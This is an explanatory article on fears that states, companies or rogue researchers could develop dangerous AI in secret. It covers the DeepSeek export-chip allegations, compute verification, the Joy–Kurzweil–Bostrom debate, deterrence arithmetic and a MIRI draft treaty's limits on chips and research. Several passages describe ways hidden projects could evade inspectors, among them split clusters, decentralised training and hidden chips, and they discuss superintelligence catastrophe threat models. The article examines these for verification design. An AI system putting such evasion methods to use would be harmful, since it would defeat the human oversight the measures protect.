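# The worry about secret development of dangerous AI, and its role in calls to restrict research

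## What the worry about secret AI projects is

The worry about secret AI projects is that a government, a company or a small group could build a dangerous AI system where no outsider can check the work or stop it. It comes up in most discussions of whether to slow or restrict AI research, because dishonest developers may take the lead if only honest ones obey the rules. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark raised it in *When AI builds itself*, which the AI developer Anthropic published in June 2026. They wrote that training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while the others pause could inherit the lead.

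Allegations about the Chinese company DeepSeek illustrate how a company might hide AI development and how a government might detect it. On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, called Blackwell, which US export rules bar from shipment to China. According to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official thought the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used them. The official would not say how the government knew any of this, and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

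Public technical evidence came almost nine months later, in November 2026, when Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a study of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Finished weights keep traces of the values from which training started, and DePue searched for the hardware set-up that would reproduce those values. Six recent models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips. The method also correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. DePue estimates that each of the Blackwell runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 chips for two to three months. The match identifies the chips that created the starting weights, and the same chips probably did the training. It does not show where the chips were, how the companies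 got access to them or whether anyone broke the export rules.

DePue could examine these models only because the companies publish their weights. This method would find nothing if a developer kept its model to itself, and people who talk about a secret project have that kind of developer in mind. A secret project is an effort to build advanced AI whose builders conceal its existence, or its dangerous part, from those entitled to oversee it. Oversight here means checking by someone outside the project who can see the work and have it stopped. The system that people fear most is superintelligence, which a Future of Life Institute petition quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

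### Who might be hiding something

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could check whether anyone were breaking a ban on certain kinds of AI research. The paper builds on a draft treaty that he and colleagues published, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It considers three possible violators: a state running a covert programme, an established AI company, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources.

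A state with a covert AI programme hides the programme's existence from other governments, international inspectors and quite possibly most of its own legislature. Scher calls this a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. He expects such a builder to be very good at security and perhaps to own data centres that nobody else knows about. Ordinary inspection fails because inspectors cannot visit a site they don't know exists, and only the people who ordered the work are in a position to stop it.

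Established companies, by contrast, are publicly known. Scher's examples are OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect. Such a company can still conceal the purpose or results of some of its work from regulators and the public. Under the draft treaty, it could keep serving its existing models to customers but could not do research to make better ones, so a forbidden experiment would run on the same machines, and with the same staff, as many permitted ones. The company lacks oversight by an outsider with enough access to tell them apart. A similar gap exists even without a treaty. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, lists transparency first, meaning more visibility for the government and the public into AI research that AI systems carry out themselves.

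The rogue researchers Scher describes are hard to detect mostly because they work on a small scale. They may be ideologically motivated. If they make any progress, he expects it to come either slowly, with contributions from many people, or through a wholly new approach to AI. Some might work openly, since a researcher who objects to the ban on principle could publish the results. Others would hide from national authorities and their own universities, and no inspector has a remit that covers a handful of computers. They are unlikely to build a superintelligence with the resources they have. The more plausible danger is that they find a method that somebody with far more hardware then uses.

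### Compute, algorithms and data

How visible any of these builders would be depends on the inputs they need to develop AI. Researchers usually name three. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Algorithms are the methods, and algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute. Data is what a model learns from.

Two units of compute are in general use. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. If all eight billion people alive each did one operation per second on a pocket calculator, they would need about 4,000 years to do 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Quantities of chips are measured in H100-equivalents, which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines as computing power converted, by processing performance, into units of one widely used Nvidia chip, the H100.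 For example, a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also uses this unit for computing capacity.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a figure of about 130 megawatts for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, about as much as a hair dryer uses. It also cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a site with 100,000 of these chips is rare and conspicuous. Eight H100s need only about 10 kilowatts. The clusters in DePue's study fall between these sizes, and 3,000 chips would stay under 10 megawatts even if each drew twice as much power as an H100.

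Compute is therefore the input that leaves a physical trace, in electricity, buildings, heat and suppliers' order books. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that compute can be counted, that governments can deny access to it, and that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. A large state would have more trouble hiding its purchase of chips than paying for them. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* estimates that the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost, as a share of the economy, would be about $122 billion today. At the price-performance given there, that sum would buy some 2.7 million H100 chips if none of it went on buildings or power.

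Algorithms leave hardly any physical trace. They exist as code and as ideas in people's heads, and anyone who has them can copy them. The signs of secret work on algorithms are who has been hired, who has stopped publishing and who is willing to talk. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are able to push the frontier, which is few enough for an intelligence service to take an interest in them. But their experiments can be tiny. He cites Peter Barnett's study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which about half had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much arithmetic in about four days at the 35 per cent utilisation that Unemployment Labs assumes for training. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. He also reports that many ideas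 that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that wants to know whether its idea matters has to find more chips, which makes it easier to detect.

Data is as easy to copy as algorithms, and Scher thinks improvements to it could be hard to detect even at a site under inspection. But obtaining data can leave evidence outside the project. The American official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells also said that its model had probably relied on distillation, which means using an established model to train a newer one. A developer that distils a rival's model through the rival's public service has to send it a great many requests, which the rival can record.

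The objection that no inspector could ever find a secret AI project is probably right about a project that uses eight chips in a back room, but it is much weaker for one that runs 100,000 chips for months.

### Rules, checks and penalties

A government can limit AI by regulating hardware or research. A hardware rule limits who may make, buy or own chips, or what the chips may do. The American ban on shipping Blackwell chips to China is an example. A research rule bans certain kinds of research or requires a licence for them, whatever hardware the researcher uses. In October 2026 a group of researchers proposed something close to a pure hardware rule in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models (the most capable ones) but keep making chips that can only run approved models. Scher argues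 that chip controls are not enough by themselves, because better algorithms and data would keep increasing what existing chips can do, and he wants both kinds of rule.

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. These bills target the development of a particular kind of system, so they do not fit exactly into either type. Like research restrictions, they are difficult to check because an inspector has to judge what a piece of work is for, whereas an inspector checking a hardware rule can begin by counting objects.

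Verification is the set of methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. Enforcement is action to prevent or punish a known or suspected violation. Either can occur without the other. In the DeepSeek case, the official spoke with confidence about the Blackwells but declined to say whether the finding would affect a pending decision on letting the company buy a less advanced Nvidia chip.

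A government can detect a violation by noticing one secret project, but to verify compliance it has to be confident that there are none. Undeclared data centres, the sites that inspectors have not been told about, make this especially difficult. At a declared data centre, inspectors can install cameras and compare the building with its plans. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list other tools for finding undeclared ones, such as satellite images and suppliers' documents, but concede that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find with them. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in an interview for *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to establish confidently that China had stopped does not exist today. Goldstein (2026),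 in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that China would join a pause at all, in which case there would be no agreement to verify.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Researchers have debated the risk of extinction from AI for more than a decade, and prominent people had called for a pause well before 2026. The debate reached a much wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within weeks, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run rival AI companies, had all called for a slowdown, as Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported. Some people in the industry suspect that these calls are a marketing ploy or a bid for protection from competitors. Whatever the motive, a slowdown raises the question of who would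 continue development in secret. Favaro and Clark had already written that Anthropic would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and that the arrangement must not let a bad actor secretly jump ahead.

The companies' work has also become harder for outsiders to observe. Leading developers now use stronger models on internal projects than the ones they release. A company's use of an AI system within the company is called internal deployment, whether or not it ever releases the system. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release the following month. The median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output compared with using no AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. By May, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code it merged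 into its codebase.

AI systems that do research can make secrecy easier because they replace people, who might resign, gossip or blow the whistle. Scher observes that most AI research still needs both experts and compute, but that it will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at research. A covert programme could then do without most of the staff who might give it away, though it would still need chips.

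The dispute over secret projects turns on four factual questions:

1. How small can a secret project be? Fewer than eight H100-equivalents are enough to develop many new methods. The researchers writing in Mint say that training a model significantly beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.
2. How much hardware can someone hide? Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Yet Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* passes on an estimate that the United States and China, acting together, could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.
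3. How far would such a project get? The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats covert projects as a central problem in its scenario *AI 2040*. Its best guess, in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an AI-driven burst of progress run about six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8.
4. How soon would anyone find it? Members of the same group had differing intuitions about covert projects while they wrote the scenario, and they say that they remain substantially uncertain.

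## The argument and the opposite conclusions drawn from it

People who worry about secret AI projects disagree about what to do. Some want governments to ban the research. Others oppose any ban, or want their own country to build superintelligence first, or want inspectors inside every laboratory. All of them can start from the same four premises:

1. A single successful project could do harm that nobody can undo.
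2. The builders can do the work unseen.
3. Somebody has a motive to do it.
4. Unseen work is more dangerous than watched work.

The fear of irreversible harm comes partly from how powerful superintelligence might be. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for a ban, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every nation. Another reason is that people can copy software. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who finds a secret project a week after it finishes may therefore be too late. Some critics reject the premise. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*,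 a reply to another article by Miotti, argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the idea of machines wiping out humanity.

Whether developers can build dangerous AI in secret depends mostly on how many chips they need. Their motives are easier to identify, since money, military advantage or fear of a rival would each be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some officials might risk everyone's death rather than lose to a rival.

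Much of the case against bans depends on the premise that unseen work is dangerous, though this premise gets little scrutiny. One AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) called systems that companies use only internally "a big risk factor", because outsiders have less information about them. An unwatched team also has nobody outside it to point out its mistakes.

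Someone who accepts all four premises has reason to fear a secret project but still needs a further premise to get to a policy.

### Joy, Kurzweil and Bostrom

The argument is older than modern AI. In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, was worried about genetic engineering, robotics (in which he included intelligent machines) and nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of atoms. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy thought the new technologies would require no large facilities or rare materials, so individuals or small groups could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. He considered and rejected defensive shields and escape into space. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous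 technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy thought verifying such a promise would be difficult but not impossible. He expected the difficulty to be proportional to how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to verify because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and tests released radioactivity that others could measure. The new technologies would have widespread commercial uses, so inspectors would intrude on company secrets and private lives. Joy also counted on scientists to blow the whistle, even if they suffered greatly for it. His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to copy, so they could have ended up with terrorists or hostile states. However, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that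 followed and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. The Register (2000) did not find Joy's verification regime very practical.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000). He shared Joy's concerns about the dangers but disagreed with his remedy. If people abandoned broad areas of technology, he wrote, development would continue underground, and only less responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, would have the expertise. He also doubted that a government could single out a field like nanotechnology, because it grew out of a trend towards miniaturisation in all of technology. But he accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists could agree, for example, not to build anything that replicates itself in the natural environment, and regulators and police surveillance would provide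 further protection. The two men disagreed mainly about how much research to give up. A narrow ban leaves most researchers with legal work, so fewer of them have a reason to go underground.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, generalises the worry to all technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely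 that a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

He illustrates it with imaginary cases, two of which resemble secret AI projects. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery, and the danger comes from the apocalyptic residual. In "safe first strike", only powerful states can do the damage, but whichever strikes first survives, so they have strong incentives to attack. As long as training a dangerous AI takes tens of thousands of chips, a secret project is more like the safe first strike. Better algorithms could make it more like easy nukes.

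Bostrom sees only limited promise in restricting technology. In the easy-nukes story, the physicist Leo Szilard makes the discovery and cannot persuade his colleagues to keep it secret without telling them what it is. Even if the government then closes every university physics department, the physicists speculate about the reason, some of them guess it, and scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. Bostrom still thinks it sensible to avoid particularly dangerous lines of research and to develop protective technologies before harmful ones. But for a general solution he looks to much stronger global governance and to surveillance that can stop almost any forbidden act. In his most extreme example, everybody wears a tag that continuously records video and sound. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Bostrom acknowledges that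 such a system could help a despotic regime, and he does not judge whether it would be worth having.

Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like easy nukes, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a fair point about weapons but less reassuring about AI, because the builders of a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe unintentionally by underestimating the risk.

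### Four conclusions and what each one adds

People who want governments to restrict the research itself must believe that a ban would stop enough of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it would in *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that a single paper in 2017 started the boom in large language models. More breakthroughs could let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, and preventing superintelligence would then require far more onerous measures. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking and that some researchers might form an underground network. But they expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies, and they would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies. The figure of 99.9 per cent is a guess, and the people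 who carry on are likely to be more determined, and probably less cautious, than those who stop.

Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only eight after a little under nine years at the slowest rate, or just over two years at the fastest. He concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also expects such rules to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

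Those who oppose a ban because of secret projects believe it would add more danger from hidden or foreign projects than it removed from open ones. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues, adapting an old slogan, that if governments outlaw superintelligence, only outlaws will develop it. It predicts that a Western ban would leave China to accelerate unchecked while rogue states worked covertly and criminals used leaked code. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken national security. Inside Telecom's account of his case, *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea*, includes the claim that a ban would drive research underground or to less trustworthy states. In an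 ITIF statement (2026), Castro also objected that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and savings for families, an objection that doesn't depend on whether anyone would develop AI in secret.

The Mindplex article ends by calling for a race, because it holds that only "good" superintelligence can protect people from the bad kind. This assumes that the winners could control what they built and use it to hold off everyone who came later. If nobody can control superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds it first. Bostrom recalls that many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of Nazi Germany getting the atomic bomb first. They kept working after Germany's defeat. Being first did not keep others from getting the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects racing to promote secrecy, so a race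 could also make secret projects more common.

A requirement of openness works only if outsiders get enough access and can recognise dangerous work when they see it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, much of which the companies already keep. To the objection that this would expose trade secrets, the article replies that states can easily steal them anyway. To find projects outside the known companies, governments would get production and sales records from chip makers and compare them with the chips that companies had declared. These measures require no new technology, but they do require permission, which no government will give for a project that it denies having.

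People can combine these conclusions. AI Frontiers calls for inspectors so that governments can enforce a slowdown, and Joy wanted transparency so that they could enforce relinquishment. But Castro recommends audits and incident monitoring instead of a ban.

### Whether a ban would make things worse

A ban that drives research into secrecy backfires only if the risk of catastrophe under the ban, including the risk from every secret project it causes, is higher than the risk without it. Yudkowsky and Soares already concede that some people would cheat, but that alone doesn't show that a ban would backfire.

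Some invented numbers illustrate the comparison. Suppose that without a ban there are ten open projects, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent. Now suppose that a ban closes all ten and leads to one secret project. It has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding undetected and, if it succeeds, a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. In this example the ban lowers the risk even though somebody breaks it recklessly.

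The result is easy to reverse. Two secret projects of this kind would bring the risk to 19 per cent, slightly more than with no ban. Three projects, each with a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, would bring it to 1 − 0.85<sup>3</sup>, or about 39 per cent, which is double the risk with no ban.

The 18 per cent also depends on the ten open projects being independent. Companies use similar methods, so their systems might all turn out safe or all fail together. In the extreme case, the ten projects carry a joint risk of only 2 per cent, less than the 10 per cent from even one secret project. But only secret projects that would not have existed without a ban count against the ban. If the single secret project would have gone ahead anyway, the risk without a ban is about 26 per cent, because the ten open projects add to it.

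The most important assumption is how dangerous secrecy is. If all the open projects succeed, a successful secret project in these examples is 25 times as likely as an open one to end in catastrophe. If a successful secret project were only as dangerous as an open one, at 2 per cent, the three secret projects would carry a combined risk of less than 2 per cent. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and there are reasons to doubt it is so large. Today's companies work in the open without much oversight. In testimony to Canadian MPs published by openparliament.ca, Connor Leahy, who wants governments to stop superintelligence, said that companies advertise it as their goal and that "this is not a secret operation". The work continues anyway, and it may not stay in the open. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed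 the question expected companies to keep AI systems capable of research internal, while only a fifth expected them to release such systems. The realistic alternative to a ban may therefore be a race between companies that already hide some of their most important work.

A ban in one country could also shift research to less careful countries. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the ten open projects are in a country that bans them. The other five carry a total risk of about 10 per cent if nothing else changes. But if the ban leads them to take twice as much risk, at 4 per cent each, the total returns to 18 per cent, and the country has given up its own projects without reducing the risk. This is a serious objection to a ban by the United States alone, but most advocates don't propose that. Miotti, for example, would pair a domestic ban with an international effort to prevent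 superintelligence everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of critics who miss the difference, with a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. The main worry about a mutual ban is that some of the countries that agreed to it would cheat.

These sums also leave out how long development takes. A secret project with few chips would probably take longer than an open one, so even a ban that eventually fails could delay a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks a delay can help even if every dangerous technology will eventually be developed, since protective technologies may be developed in the meantime.

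### When the risk of detection deters cheating

The number of secret projects under a ban depends partly on whether cheating pays. Let *G* be what a cheat gains if nobody finds out, *L* what the cheat loses if the overseers find out, and *d* the probability that they do. On average, cheating is worth

(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *L*.

This is negative when *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*), so a would-be cheat who weighs only gains and losses will then obey the rules. If the gain and the loss are equal, detection has to be more likely than not. If the gain is nine times the loss, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90 per cent. Superintelligence could easily be a case like this, because the prize might be dominance over every rival while the penalty might only be economic sanctions. A government that has already built a superintelligence may also be beyond punishment, so *d* should count only detection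 before that point.

Overseers can lower the threshold by raising the penalty or reducing the expected gain, which is the value of the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. If the prize is worth 30 times the penalty and the chance of success is 30 per cent, the expected gain is nine times the penalty and the threshold is 90 per cent. If limits on chips cut the chance of success to 3 per cent, the threshold falls to about 47 per cent. Hardware controls can therefore help to deter cheating even if they never expose a cheater.

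The calculation changes if a government tempted to cheat believes that success would kill everyone. A government certain of this would have nothing to gain from success, so it would not cheat even if nobody were watching. A less certain government might still hold back. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that success kills everyone, *V* the value it puts on a success that goes well, and *K* the harm it assigns to extinction. Success is then worth having only if *q* is less than *V*/(*V* + *K*). If the government considers extinction nine times as bad as victory is good, any risk above 10 per cent will deter it. If it persuades its rivals that the danger is real, they will have less reason to cheat too. It may also impose harsher penalties on anyone who does.

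Shared fear is a limited deterrent, however. Estimates of the risk differ, and the actor with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this the unilateralist's curse. To use invented numbers again, if 20 governments and companies could each build the system, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of deciding the risk was acceptable, the chance that at least one would try is 64 per cent. An actor may also plan to cheat by going only slightly beyond the agreed limit, expecting a large advantage over rivals for little added risk.

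Fear of a rival can cancel the deterrent effect of the danger of extinction. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks their leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk. A government that expects a rival to build superintelligence regardless faces the danger of extinction whether or not it cheats, so that danger no longer gives it a reason to hold back. It may therefore start a secret project merely because it suspects that a rival has one.

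Yudkowsky and Soares report that some people in the AI industry proudly say humanity should die to AIs. For sufficiently destructive technologies, Bostrom argues, deterrence would be inadequate even if the authorities were certain to catch every perpetrator, because the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause a catastrophe, do not care about punishment. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how few it would take to cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, removing 99.9 per cent of them, or about ten halvings, would eliminate at least half of the risk. But the 99.9 per cent whom Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban to deter are mostly ordinary people with careers to lose, and the ban would do much less to stop anyone willing to die.

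### Whether the worry can be proved wrong

A sceptic can complain that the worry about secret projects is unfalsifiable. If inspectors find a secret project, the worry is confirmed, and if they find nothing, people who hold it can say the project is well hidden. Castro makes the related complaint that proposals to ban superintelligence rest on speculation instead of evidence.

The charge is fair against anyone who treats an empty search as a sign of skilful hiding. Finding nothing should never make a secret project seem more likely. The better the search, the less likely the project should seem afterwards. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has a secret project. If a search that would find 90 per cent of such projects finds nothing, the probability falls to (0.3 × 0.1)/(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7), or about 4 per cent. If the search would find only 10 per cent of them,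 the probability falls only to about 28 per cent, and the analyst is right to stay worried.

People who worry about secret AI development can make their claim testable by saying in advance how large a project they have in mind and which methods should find it. A search that finds nothing should be strong evidence against the existence of a site with 100,000 chips, but only weak evidence against a cluster of eight. Researchers can measure how well a method works by trying it on cases where they know the answer, as Will DePue did with his hardware test.

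Barnett points out that the worry matters for policy even if no secret projects exist, because each state in an agreement to stop has to be able to confirm that its rivals have none. Even an honest government may find it hard to show that it has no secret project. It may have ordinary military reasons to keep inspectors out of a data centre or a classified research programme, and its refusal will look to rivals just like a cheat's. Barnett suggests that recruitment might help to tell the two apart, because a government may find it difficult to hire top researchers without anyone noticing. He is less hopeful once somebody has trained a dangerous model. If other states know that it exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, even after deleting them all.

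## What proposals to restrict AI research say about secret projects

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and his colleagues know that no government would sign it today, and they call their numbers guesses. The first article forbids the development of superintelligence, and most of the others exist because a signatory, or somebody on its territory, might continue in secret.

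Even the treaty's definitions account for concealment. Any AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its developers say it was for. An inspector who finds an undeclared training run therefore doesn't have to prove intent.

### Limits on chips and training

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and put it in a declared data centre under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. To keep owners from evading the limit by splitting up a large cluster, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by very fast connections, or work on a task together. It also bars owners of smaller sets from pooling them or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring.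 A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so that owners can't keep good chips by reporting them as broken.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and member countries would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. The treaty's governing council could cap yearly chip production to prevent countries from stockpiling hardware and then leaving. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters during that year.

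The limits on training depend on the total number of FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval necessary | Up to about a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | A week to two years |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Ban | More than ten weeks |
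| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban | More than two years |

The times are based on chips running at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format. Someone with the largest legal unmonitored cluster could train small models freely but would need two years to reach the training threshold for the outright ban.

That ban has a low threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. The threshold leaves a wide margin because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The tighter limit on further training is aimed at older models whose weights are already public. Governments can't recall those weights, but they may be able to stop anyone from improving them much.

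In a later reply to the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain hidden despite these measures. Such a wide range is hard to plan around, and even its lower end is 625 times the limit for an unmonitored cluster. The number should fall as hidden chips wear out, though MIRI knows of no good figures for how long that takes.

### Why the draft restricts research too

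Suppose inspectors did far better than that, and a cheat had only one cluster of 16 H100s. Training a model with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take two years. But Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to a third each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites. After one year, the cheat could train an equally capable model in about eight months, and after three years in 27 days. To keep the same control, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five, then two, and in the third year to less than one. They would eventually have to search homes for gaming computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try.

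Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, a gain equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such discovery.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would make it much more capable or much cheaper to train;
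- decentralised training methods, which spread one training run over many sites, where these would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored data centres, and methods designed to evade the limits on training;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Decentralised training is on the list because a developer who could train a large model on hundreds of small clusters would have no large site for inspectors to find. More efficient chips raise a similar problem, since a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

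An international research office would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. The list is long because a project might be split across borders, with a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Banned experiments would be illegal at any scale, even on a laptop, although training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would otherwise need no approval.

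The draft's weak point is its definition of restricted research. MIRI admits that it does not yet have a good, specific and workable one, and that it has not settled on a way to verify the ban. The draft exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities, but researchers often can't tell in advance whether it will. For example, the transformer first appeared in a paper on machine translation, and an official reading a proposal for that project in 2016 could reasonably have approved it.

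MIRI is still cautiously optimistic, mainly because few people do the most important work. A guess in MIRI's reply is that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate. On that guess, the cheat with 16 chips would have to wait nine years instead of three for the 27-day training run. The delay would be valuable, but the limit on chips would still fail eventually.

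The guess also depends on people doing the research. MIRI's reply treats AI systems as not yet good enough to drive progress, and the draft lets data centres keep running existing models partly because the models available in August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much. By May 2026, Claude models were writing most of Anthropic's code. A treaty signed now would leave much more capable models in use, and inspectors would have to check what those models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. The authors expected this problem, which is one reason they wanted governments to act early.

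### What happens to a cheat

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days, and the council can order an inspection with access to the site within 24 hours. However, the council must be unanimous, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre or a finding that it was in breach.

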